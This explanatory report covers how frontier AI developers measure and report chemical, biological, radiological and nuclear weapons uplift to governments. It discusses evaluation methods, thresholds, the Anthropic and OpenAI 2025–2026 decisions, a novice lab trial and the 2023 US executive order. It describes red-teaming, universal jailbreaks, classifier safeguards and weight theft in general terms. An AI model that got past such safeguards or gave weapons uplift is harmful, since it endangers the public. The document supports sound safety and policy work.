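# Reporting chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from frontier AI to governments

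## What is reported, about which hazards, and why governments want it

CBRN reporting means telling governments what frontier AI models could contribute to a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at any given time, and the companies that build them, called developers or labs, do the reporting. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer usually tests whether it could help someone prepare an attack. Since 2023, the United States, some of its states, the European Union and the United Kingdom have all sought the results of these tests, whether by executive order, statute, code of practice or voluntary agreement.

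Governments want these reports because developers know more about new models than they do. A developer can test a model for weeks before anyone outside the company has heard of it, and can watch how people use it after release. But it has no police force, vaccine stocks or power to close a laboratory. Governments have all of these and a duty to protect the public, yet without some reporting arrangement they first see a new model when the public does. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes an "inherent information deficit between industry and government" and gives as an example the early drafts of the EU's AI Act, which left out frontier models altogether. In June 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security warned that AI could improve hostile actors' ability to "conceptualize and conduct CBRN attacks", as Bloomberg Government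 reported in *AI's Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024).

### What holds an attacker back

Developers and analysts mostly treat CBRN risk as a problem of people misusing a capable model. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes it as intentional harm by humans, who use a model to carry out an attack more efficiently. Somebody still has to want the attack and do the physical work, so how much a model matters depends on whether that person was held back by a lack of knowledge, materials or practical skill, or by the difficulty of working at a scale that would harm many people.

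Much of the basic science of chemical weapons is old and public. Obtaining the materials and producing enough for mass harm is harder, since governments control many of the ingredients and large quantities are needed. A model cannot supply a controlled substance, but it can explain a procedure or work out why one failed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a February 2026 expert review of the evidence, lists guidance on technical and regulatory obstacles among the things current systems can provide.

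Biological weapons depend more on skill. Laboratory work relies on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn at the bench and seldom write down, and AI assistance might make the most difference here. The same review cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. However, a novice who knows why an experiment failed may still be unable to fix it by hand, and some experts maintain that equipment, regulated materials and complex procedures remain serious barriers. Other trends are lowering those barriers. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, argue that capabilities once confined to state programmes are reaching new actors, partly through AI and partly through cheaper DNA synthesis and laboratory automation. According to Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify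 biological, chemical threats* (2024), the 2024 Homeland Security report had already singled out cloud laboratories, which run experiments to order for remote customers, as a way to do this work without having one's own laboratory.

A radiological weapon causes harm through radiation or contamination, without a nuclear explosion, so it is easier to engineer than a nuclear weapon. The main obstacle is obtaining radioactive material, which governments license and track. An AI model could help someone plan how to overcome that obstacle, but they would still have to obtain the material.

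OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal duties on severe risks, lists fissile material and specialised equipment as physical barriers to building a nuclear weapon, and adds that a large body of the expertise remains secret. A model could conceivably supply only the expertise. The framework also counts help in gaining access to an existing weapon or its materials as a risk.

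### Uplift, and what it is measured against

Developers' tests are meant to measure a model's "uplift", which is how much more a person can achieve with the model than with whatever else is available. A dangerous fact in a model's answer is weak evidence of uplift if the same fact is on the first page of a web search.

How much uplift a model appears to give depends on which other tools it is compared with. Most evaluations use web search as the baseline. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts this for attackers with little training, but recommends adding specialist textbooks and technical documents for skilled ones, and also taking other language models into account. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) instead compares a model with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. If the baseline is updated to include rival models,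 each release can show almost no uplift even as the total help available to attackers keeps growing. A fixed baseline makes that growth visible. An official who receives reports of "meaningful uplift" from two companies cannot compare them without knowing which baseline each used.

The largest published attempt to measure uplift across all four hazards is Amazon's *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, July 2026). In it, 527 people with little relevant training wrote attack plans, on paper only, under controlled conditions. One group had internet search. Another had a pre-release model from the start. A third planned with search alone, then revised the plan using the model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones had involved the model. Uplift counted as material only if the improvement was statistically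 significant, was at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appeared both when people planned from scratch and when they revised.

Only the radiological plans met that test, and biology showed the least uplift of the four hazards. Yet for every hazard, the experts rated the model's instruction as at least as good as an expert's in a substantial share of cases, from 19% in biology to 69% in chemistry. From the same experiment, a developer could truthfully report "expert-level instruction" on all four hazards or "material uplift" on only one. Amazon then retrained the model and tightened its content filters, and Gupta and colleagues report that the revised version no longer exceeded the threshold.

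Nobody carried out any of these plans, so the experts' scores are predictions of whether they would have worked. All uplift research has a similar limitation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that a realistic study of help with weapons could itself breach national security law or the treaties banning biological and chemical weapons. Researchers instead use harmless stand-ins, such as making a pharmaceutical or growing low-risk bacteria, and infer how much a model would help with a real weapon. Early uplift studies found little or no effect, but they were small, their participants may not have resembled real attackers, and the models they used were soon outdated. A later study, of models without their usual safeguards, found that they helped substantially with stand-in tasks for acquiring a biological weapon. The evidence now gives more reason for concern, but it does not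 establish how large the effect would be outside a test.

### Thresholds, frameworks and system cards

Developers use capability thresholds to turn test results into decisions. A threshold is a level of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, at which the company promises stronger safeguards. A typical example is OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, which a model reaches when it can give someone with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could provide. OpenAI promises to have safeguards against misuse in place before releasing such a model. A model reaches the higher "Critical" threshold when it can help an expert develop a dangerous new kind of threat, or can run the whole process by itself through laboratory equipment. OpenAI says it would then halt further development until it has worked out adequate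 safeguards.

Companies make such promises in a safety framework, a published policy on which severe risks the company tests for, where its thresholds lie and what it does when a model reaches one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found twelve companies with a framework in December 2025, and nine of the twelve had capability thresholds. A company can rewrite its own framework, though some of the laws in later sections now require companies to have one.

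The results appear in a system card, which a developer publishes alongside a model to describe the tests, findings and safeguards. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports evaluations on chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and the risk of the model acting against its developer's intentions. Because system cards are public, they cannot describe in detail where a model is most useful for making weapons without helping people who want to make them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers publish chemical and biological results in varying detail or withhold them entirely. There is therefore a case for a private channel to government even where the public documents are good.

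### Biology at the front, nuclear at the back

These documents give the four hazards unequal attention. By METR's table, six of the twelve companies named all four in their frameworks, five named only biological threats or only biological and chemical ones, and Cohere named neither. The depth of testing is even more uneven. *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that even chemistry, the hazard closest to biology in method, has received less evaluation than biology.

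The main reason developers give for prioritizing biology is severity. A disease that passes from person to person can keep doing harm long after its release, which no quantity of a toxic chemical will do. In a footnote to its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI says that it will build safeguards against both biological and chemical risks but give priority to biological tests and use them as the indicator for chemistry as well. This is a reasonable shortcut if the two abilities rise together. Amazon's results suggest that they need not, since the same model gave expert-rated instruction more than three times as often in chemistry as in biology. Under a rule like OpenAI's, a model that is unusually capable in chemistry could stay below the joint threshold. Ranking hazards by severity is also of little help in identifying where uplift is greatest today. Amazon confirmed uplift only for radiological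 hazards, which half the frameworks in METR's table did not name.

Nuclear risk poses a different problem, because the developer does not know the right answers. A tester has to know how to build a bomb to judge whether a model's reply would help someone build one, and governments keep that knowledge secret. A private company that tried to assemble a thorough nuclear test would be collecting the information that secrecy laws are meant to contain. OpenAI concludes that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context". Its 2025 *Preparedness Framework* therefore left nuclear and radiological threats as research topics, outside the categories that OpenAI measures at each covered release.

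A company can do rather little alone to assess these risks. Google reports in the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) that it tested the model's biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge with multiple-choice questions from an internal set and judged that knowledge to be low. Such questions measure recall, and they give little indication of whether a long conversation with the model would help a determined person make progress toward causing harm.

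Anthropic turned to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for the nuclear stockpile, whose staff spent a year probing its Claude models in a secure environment, according to the company's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*. The NNSA then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that people without clearance could see, which the company used to build an automatic filter for worrying conversations. The filter caught 94.8% of the weapons queries in artificial test cases with no false alarms, but in real traffic it wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East. The agency's findings about the models stayed private, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

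For nuclear weapons, the developer has the model and the government has the means of judging it, so they must work together to reach a finding. This differs from the usual picture of reporting, in which the developer already knows the risk and informs the government.

### Three kinds of report

People use "reporting" for at least three different acts, and much confusion about the laws comes from running them together.

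A capability finding is a conclusion that a model can, or may be able to, give dangerous help, whether or not anyone has misused it. Suppose a developer finds, a month before release, that volunteers with one college course in biology can use the new model to solve laboratory problems they usually can't. No harm has occurred yet, but the developer tells a government testing institute what it found and what it intends to do about it.

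An incident report is a notice that something has happened. Suppose the same developer discovers that an intruder has copied the model's weights, the files of numbers that make up the trained model, and can now run it without any safeguards. The developer notifies the state's emergency office.

A misuse referral concerns a person. Suppose that over ten days one user of the released model asks how to obtain a restricted toxic substance, then asks about the ventilation of a particular building. The developer's safety staff read the exchange and call the police.

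Each kind of report has its own trigger, natural recipient and timescale. A duty to report incidents does not cover the volunteers' results on the laboratory problems, because a worrying test result has not harmed anyone. If the capability it reveals later leads to an incident, a report at that point comes too late for governments to prepare. A duty to disclose test results would cover the volunteers' results but not the stranger asking about ventilation, who may be using a model that passed every test. The police officer who takes the call about him learns his name and address, but probably not how capable the model is or how many others are asking it the same things.

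The AI Incident Database, an earlier voluntary scheme established by the Partnership on AI, has the same gap. It held more than 2,000 reports of harm when Kolt and colleagues examined it, but they point out that it is limited to tangible harms from systems already in use and does not track anticipated risks, vulnerabilities or near misses. It would therefore miss a catastrophic capability that nobody has used yet. Companies also separate incident response from capability evaluation. OpenAI's framework has an incident response plan for events that come to light through monitoring, employees, users or the press, and staff then check whether the law requires a notice. Its judgements about a model's capabilities come from evaluations, so a law that applies only to incidents does not cover those judgements.

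### The case for reporting

The 2024 proposal by Kolt and colleagues is still a useful description of what a fuller reporting system would contain. Several of them worked at Google DeepMind, so their account of why companies withhold information draws on some inside knowledge. They sort the information to be reported into three groups. Details of how a developer trains and deploys its models would go only to governments, since competitors could exploit them. Information about risks and harms, including test results, incidents, near misses and evidence of dangerous capabilities, would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contribute reports of their own. Information about safeguards would go to the same recipients. For biology, they ask for test results and the information needed to judge them: who did the testing, with what skills and tools, and how much the model improved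 on methods that do not involve AI. They would also have developers record breaches of their usage policies, which comes close to covering misuse.

The paper says a government recipient should have the security to protect what it receives, the technical competence to understand it, the resources and legal authority to respond, and enough independence to respond impartially. It says any one office is unlikely to have all the expertise, and suggests sending biological findings to biosecurity agencies and cyber findings to cyber agencies.

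Firms have understandable reasons to report less than they know. A report can reveal trade secrets, damage a firm's reputation or supply evidence for a lawsuit, and a firm takes these risks alone if its rivals do not report. The paper's remedies include legal protection for those who report, removal of the company's name before a report goes to competitors or outside experts, deposits that developers earn back by taking part in good faith, and penalties for false or negligent reporting.

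Beneath the detail, the argument that reporting protects the public rests on four premises:

1. The developer detects the danger.
2. It reports what it found, fully and truthfully.
3. The report reaches the right office in time.
4. That office can do something useful with it.

All four premises have to hold. Even an excellent report or response team won't protect people if the office receiving the report has no biologist, or if the team first learns of the danger from the press. If each premise independently had a 90% chance of holding, all four would hold only about two-thirds of the time.

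The premises are probably not independent, either. Kolt and colleagues warn that a legal obligation to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously, in which case a law written to secure the second premise would weaken the first. As for the third, a report that travels quickly and widely is more likely to reach someone who can act on it, but also more likely to leak to someone who would misuse it. Kolt and colleagues leave open whether a developer should have to report a set number of days before release or on crossing a capability threshold. How well each premise holds in practice depends on the particular law, company and office. Reporting starts with detection, and with how a developer decides that a model has become dangerous when its own tests cannot settle the matter. Anthropic has already made that judgement more than once. MCNAIR's external *Review of the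 CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that the company treats several Claude models as able to help people with basic training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons.

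## How Anthropic and OpenAI decided that models had reached biological risk thresholds

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model with safeguards meant for models that could help a beginner make a biological weapon. They did so because they were no longer confident that their models could not give this help, although neither company had shown that its model could. Each published a document explaining its reasoning.

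Both companies follow much the same process from testing to announcement. They test several snapshots of the model during training. Many of the tests use a "helpful-only" version, which seldom refuses dangerous requests, because refusals would hide what the model knows. Specialists then write up the results. At Anthropic, colleagues comment on the write-up before the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety framework, makes the final decision. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends a rating. The public learns the outcome from the system card, which omits some information. For example, OpenAI's card only summarises the internal report on its safeguards, which contains details an attacker could use.

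### What each kind of test can show

Anthropic divides its tests into rule-out and rule-in tests. A rule-out test aims to show that a model is below a threshold. If the model does badly enough, it probably lacks the relevant ability. A rule-in test aims to show that a model has crossed the threshold, which takes consistent success at realistic tasks and usually requires human volunteers. Most tests are rule-out tests because rule-in tests are much harder to run. If a model does too well to be ruled out, and nobody has completed a rule-in test, the developer cannot tell whether the model has crossed the threshold.

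The easiest tests to run are sets of questions, which a developer can use on every snapshot of a model. Several companies use the Virology Capabilities Test, written by the biosecurity research group SecureBio, in which many questions combine text with images. Human experts average 22.1% on its strictest version, which counts an answer only if it includes every correct option and no wrong ones. A model score well below that would be somewhat reassuring. But by May 2025 even Anthropic's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had scored higher than the experts, and Anthropic considered the test saturated. Claude Mythos 5's score of 56% in June 2026 therefore adds little to what the company already knew.

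How a model compares with experts also depends on which questions the developer asks. OpenAI gave its models faulty laboratory protocols to correct, and every model scored below the median of 19 scientists with PhDs. On another set of questions, about tacit knowledge, every model scored above the 80th percentile of PhD experts. A developer could report either result to a government as a comparison with experts. A model that can browse the web may also find the answers online, so its score is weak evidence that it can reason through a new problem.

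Developers also set longer tasks, in which the model uses software tools to complete a series of steps. For two such virology tasks, Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling the ability out and a score above 80% as ruling it in. These scores can also be misleading. On one of the tasks, Claude Mythos 5 scored 77%, slightly below two of its predecessors, because it wrote shorter answers and skipped small steps that earned credit. Anthropic did not interpret the lower score as a loss of ability, but an official who saw only the scores might have thought the newer model was slightly safer.

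Expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from a model, takes more time and money. It can reveal problems that no fixed question covers, such as a fluent plan with one mistake that would ruin the work. The result is a written judgement that is hard to compare with anyone else's. Experts also differ from the people in most threat models because they know what to ask and can tell when an answer is wrong. Anthropic reported that the chemists who tested Claude Mythos 5 got more out of it the more expertise they had.

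Planning exercises use participants without that expertise. They are usually small, although Amazon's study, described in the previous section, had 527 participants. Few companies had run any by mid-2025. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) found that only Anthropic, out of seven developers, had reported a human uplift trial. A planning exercise can show whether a model improves people's plans, but not whether they could carry them out.

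Testing what beginners can do in a laboratory requires equipment, supervision and months of work, and even these trials use harmless stand-ins for the dangerous steps. They provide the most realistic evidence available, but the results arrive long after the developer has had to decide whether to release the model.

### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Before May 2025 it had released every model under ASL-2, which includes training the model to refuse dangerous requests. ASL-3 applies when a model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain CBRN weapons and use them. Anthropic measured that help against the tools available in 2023, while OpenAI's framework used a 2021 baseline.

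Anthropic had expected to need ASL-3 soon. Its previous model fell below the threshold but had improved on some biological tests. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that after releasing that model, the company decided to apply ASL-3 protections to its next frontier model whether or not the test results required them. This gave it time to build the safeguards and find their faults. The date of the announcement therefore depended partly on when the safeguards were ready.

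The most direct evidence about Claude Opus 4 came from a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group averaged 25% and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times. Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable and that five times or more would add significant risk.

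The ratio of 2.53 was below the 2.8 threshold, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out ASL-3. That was reasonable for a trial of this size, because the ratio would have passed 2.8 if the internet group had averaged 22% instead of 25%. However, every participant's plan, including those written with Opus 4, contained at least one critical failure, so a plan could earn most of the marks and still not work.

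The remaining evidence was mixed. Deloitte's specialists reported substantially increased risk in parts of the process, but also errors that would have stopped many attackers. On the two long virology tasks, Opus 4 scored 0.83, just above the rule-in mark, and 0.72, below it. It did better than experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than the previous model and well short of the 27 that would have caused concern, though Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable. Some outside testers said that Opus 4 behaved differently in kind from any model they had seen.

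Anthropic said it was unsure how much hands-on skill matters compared with theory, and some of the experts it surveyed thought people exaggerate how much of a barrier tacit knowledge is. It also said it did not know how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the world, so it used a probabilistic model to estimate this. It kept some thresholds and results out of the published card but shared the full assessment with its outside testers.

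The announcement concerned a "CBRN" threshold, though nearly all of the company's own evidence was biological. The company relied on the British and American government institutes for chemical analysis and ran no chemical tests itself. It left nuclear and radiological testing to the NNSA. Its new filters at first covered only biological weapons. A minister who read that a model had come close to a CBRN threshold could easily have assumed that the finding applied to all four hazards.

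Anthropic designed the ASL-3 safeguards on the assumption that an attacker would need long, repeated help. Its main worry was therefore a "universal jailbreak", a way of wording requests that reliably gets past a model's defences and would let someone ask question after question. Separate AI models called classifiers now scan users' messages and Claude's replies, and block a narrow range of harmful material as it appears. Slower monitoring checks conversations afterwards. Anthropic pays outside researchers who find universal jailbreaks, watches forums and black markets for others, and aims to strengthen the classifiers against a new one within days to weeks. It also exempts some vetted organisations from certain blocks so that legitimate research can continue.

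The other half of ASL-3 protects the model's weights from theft. Anthropic described more than 100 security controls. One limits how fast data can leave the company's secure systems, which makes it harder to copy files as large as the weights before anyone notices. The controls mainly target sophisticated non-state attackers, so they offer less assurance against states.

Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. It was more certain that the model was far below the next level, ASL-4, which concerns help to state programmes with moderate resources. Anthropic has continued to describe the May 2025 decision as precautionary.

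### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

Two months later, OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent "High" for biological risk, the first of its products to receive that rating (Fortune, 2025). ChatGPT agent could browse the web, run code and carry out tasks for a user. Like ASL-3, the "High" threshold concerns help for people with little training.

OpenAI acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. But it argued that earlier models were already on the edge of the threshold and that each new one was only slightly better than the last. If the company compared each model only with its predecessor, it might never notice which release crossed the threshold. OpenAI therefore decided to act as if this model had crossed it.

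ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on virology troubleshooting, and SecureBio's testers put it at about the level of OpenAI's o3 on most tasks. It did better on tasks that involved finding and combining many sources. On ten very hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature, it answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. The testers thought this ability would be useful to a malicious actor, because the agent could find obscure publications and handle several parts of a request at once.

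Seven biosafety and biosecurity experts also spent three to five hours each with a helpful-only version. They thought it would most benefit graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, who already had laboratory experience and some judgement. They said an undergraduate would still need practical skills, and the model's mistakes could waste months of work and thousands of dollars even for a semi-experienced person. On this evidence, the model most helped people more skilled than the novices in OpenAI's definition. OpenAI's threat model partly allowed for this, because it also covered experts who use the model to make, modify or deploy known threats.

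The card also reports a study in which novices with science backgrounds outside biology took two one-hour quizzes about known biological threats. They took one with search engines and other resources, and the other with ChatGPT agent as well. With the agent, average scores rose from 44.7% to 50.5% on one topic and fell from 37.8% to 36.9% on the other. OpenAI had designed the study to detect a large effect and concluded that there wasn't one, though a smaller effect remains possible. More importantly, the participants used a version of the product with its safeguards on, so the study is evidence of how well the refusals and filters worked, but little evidence of what the model could do for someone who got around them.

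Those safeguards had several layers. OpenAI trained the model to refuse help with weapons and to give only general answers about biology that could be used for either medicine or harm. One classifier identified conversations about biology, and a second, slower model checked whether each reply was safe to show. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the second model caught 84% of the dangerous material, and about a third of what it flagged was acceptable. Sixteen testers with relevant PhDs made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded the company's internal limits for biological risk. OpenAI fixed these or decided on review that the content was allowed. Government testers also found flaws, which a later section covers.

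OpenAI expected an attacker to need weeks or months of persistent questioning, which would give its staff a chance to notice. They can ban an account and, in extreme cases, notify the police. The finding that a model might be dangerous therefore leads the company to watch its users more closely, and this leads directly to the misuse referrals described in the previous section.

*Risky Business*, an assessment by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce the threat from weapons of mass destruction, praised OpenAI for choosing the "High" rating without waiting for proof. In August 2025 OpenAI gave the same rating to gpt-5-thinking, one of the two main models in GPT-5.

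### A laboratory trial of the same generation

Both companies had left open whether models like these would help a beginner in a laboratory. Ho and Berg (2025) had raised the general problem in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, within a month of the Opus 4 release. A randomized trial was already in preparation and began that June.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks, participants worked alone for four hours a day on five tasks that together represented making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The virus they tried to produce was harmless. They had a fully equipped laboratory, a list of materials, some of them irrelevant, and no instruction beyond safety training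 and a short course on using chatbots. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Claude Opus 4 was available from the first day. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The study's main measure, registered in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four participants with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The difference is far too small to distinguish from chance.

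Other measures were more favourable to the models. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Its members also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps more often. They struggled with assembling DNA, for which the models often proposed incorrect sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because video shows technique better than text. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells.

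After seeing how few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI help made success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with a moderate hindrance, no effect or more than a doubling, but some increase is most likely, with a probability of about 85%. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

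A health ministry official summarising the trial for a minister could safely write that completing this work was hard for beginners with or without AI, since 144 of the 153 failed. The official could also write that mid-2025 models, used in this way, are unlikely to give beginners a very large benefit. The combined analysis of the three core tasks estimates that using a model multiplies the success rate by between 0.69 and 2.35. If about 7 in 100 beginners would succeed with the internet alone, roughly 5 to 16 in 100 would succeed with a model.

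The trial does not show that AI gives beginners no help. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but the real rates were so much lower that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Its null result is therefore weak evidence. The trial also did not measure how much AI would help a trained biologist. It left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it simplified some of the tasks. Participants did not have to combine the steps into a complete project. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

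The result also bears on Anthropic's decision about Opus 4. In the planning trial, Opus 4 multiplied scores by about 2.5. In the laboratory, a group with access to Opus 4 and competing models improved by a factor of perhaps 1.4 on a typical task. The two trials measured different things, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they are consistent with the researchers' conclusion that success on paper may overstate success in the laboratory. I would not infer from this that the safeguards were unnecessary, because the top of the interval still allows for a substantial effect and an actual attacker could take longer than eight weeks.

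The newest models in the paper were already six months old when it appeared in February 2026. Newer ones scored better on biology tests, and users had had more practice with them. A government that waited for a laboratory trial before acting would always be relying on evidence about the previous generation of models.

### CB-1, CB-2 and the models of 2026

Anthropic has since moved to two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain, and then use, known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. This is close to the old ASL-3 threshold. A model reaches CB-2 if it can replace the expertise whose scarcity currently limits the development of new weapons, so that a well-resourced team would not need to recruit one of "a small number of world-leading specialists".

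In June 2026 Anthropic applied both to one underlying model, which it released in two forms. Claude Fable 5 has extra safeguards and is available to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 lacks those safeguards and is limited to vetted users.

Anthropic made the CB-1 decision quickly. It said that it was hard to be fully confident whether the model passed the threshold, and that it would treat the model as CB-1 by default unless it saw compelling evidence to the contrary. It added that it may examine such questions in less detail once the necessary safeguards are in place, because the answer then matters less. This makes sense for a company deciding what to release, but a government may need to know how much the risk from beginners has grown since 2025, which the company has less reason to find out.

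The decision on CB-2 was closer. The strongest evidence for it came from an exercise in designing a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Six biologists with PhDs each spent 16 hours working with someone skilled in using language models. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were generalists. Two of the three generalist pairs produced better plans than any of the specialist pairs. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Anthropic concluded that the model might let a generalist replace a leading specialist on at least some tasks. However, there were only six pairs, none of them worked without the model, and the 72.5 days is an estimate.

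The model also did well at designing RNA sequences when compared with 57 skilled people. Its average design score was higher than those of three-quarters of them, and its predictions of how sequences would perform were better than those of nine-tenths. Specialists who tried to use it for chemical and biological weapons called it the strongest model they had tested, and several said it handled tasks they would otherwise have given to a consultant.

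However, five teams used the model to construct catastrophic biological scenarios, and none produced a plan without critical gaps. The model recombined published knowledge well but rarely proposed anything the reviewers thought was new. It often continued with plans after finding flaws in them, and it gave optimistic forecasts that the testers made it withdraw. Because of these weaknesses, Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". The company could not test in a laboratory whether any of the designs would have worked.

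The same card says that Mythos 5 can probably speed up well-resourced expert teams developing new biological weapons and materially improve their chances of success. This is consistent with the finding on CB-2, because that threshold depends on whether the model can replace scarce experts. A state programme that already employs such experts could benefit greatly from a model that cannot replace them. An official who asked only whether the model had crossed a threshold would be told that it had not, and would not learn about this risk.

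Anthropic responded to the concern by adding new classifiers to Fable 5 that restrict advanced biology. When one triggers in Anthropic's apps, an older Claude Opus model answers instead. Researchers with approved purposes can apply for access to the biological abilities of Mythos 5. The company said that a determined and well-resourced state would still have a significant chance of gaining access to those abilities, for example by stealing the weights, though it did not believe states were making this a priority. Anthropic judged the overall risk from new weapons to be low, but higher than for any earlier model and very uncertain.

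Anthropic reached similar conclusions about later models. In July 2026 it treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. On 1 September it concluded the same about Claude Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty", and kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5. In an outside review of that decision, MCNAIR urged the company to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties, run more trials with people and commission independent risk assessments. These requests are sensible because the crop disease exercise, Anthropic's most informative test for CB-2, involved six pairs of people, which is few for such a close judgement.

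### What "we cannot rule it out" tells a government

When a developer says it cannot rule out a dangerous capability, it means that its tests no longer provide enough evidence that its models lack that capability. The models' limitations are therefore no longer dependable protection, and safety depends more on filters and the security of the weights. This is also a warning that other companies may soon have equally capable models with weaker safeguards.

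Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gave a probability in 2025 that its model could help someone build a weapon. "Cannot rule out" might cover a 5% chance or a 60% chance, and it does not specify who would benefit or how much. The evidence did not justify responding as though the company had confirmed the danger, but a government that dismissed the statement as routine caution would be ignoring the only notice it was likely to get before release.

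An official can ask a company for the reasoning behind a designation such as ASL-3. The official can ask which test failed to clear the model and by what margin, and whether the testers used the model with its safeguards or without them. The official can also ask what the model's results were compared with, and what result would persuade the company to withdraw the precaution. For Opus 4, the answers would have included the planning trial's narrow margin and the critical failures in every plan, details that a biosecurity adviser can use and could not get from the label "ASL-3" alone.

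Anthropic now treats its leading models as CB-1 by default, so another CB-1 announcement gives little information about how the newest model differs from the last. A first statement that the company cannot rule out CB-2 would be much more informative, and Anthropic's account of Mythos 5 suggests that it may come soon.

A reporting rule might apply only when a developer concludes that a model has crossed a threshold. Such a rule would not have covered Claude Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had reached that conclusion when it released its model.

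## The US order of 2023, which first required test results to be reported

The first federal reporting duty in the United States came from an executive order on AI that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (2023), published in the Federal Register, gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require developers to report their test results, whatever the results showed and whether or not the developer considered its model dangerous. President Trump revoked the order on the day he returned to office in January 2025, four months before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.

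### Who had to report, and what

The duty applied to companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, a potential "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Its first example was a model that substantially lowers the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons. A model with safeguards still met the definition if the underlying model had these abilities, which developers also try to measure with their helpful-only versions.

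Under this definition alone, a company would have had to know that its model was dangerous before it knew whether it had to report. The order therefore used computing power as a stand-in for danger. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A company can estimate that number before training starts, without assessing whether the model could help someone make weapons.

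For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was 10²³ operations, a thousand times lower than the general threshold. Developers usually train these models with far less computing power than a chatbot needs, so the general threshold would probably not have covered them. They fit awkwardly within the order's definition, which refers to "broad data" and a wide range of uses, but the interim rule applied to "any model" above the threshold.

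Anyone who acquired or built a large computing cluster also had to report its location and capacity. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days and 10²³ in about 17 minutes, though real training runs are slower. Officials would have known where someone could train a covered model, as well as who reported training one.

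Developers had to report their current and planned training, including how they protected it from interference. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights, how the weights were protected from theft, and the results of red-team tests, along with what the company had done in response to those results.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any red-teaming they had conducted on four dangers. The first was that a model would make it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire and use biological weapons. The others were finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication.

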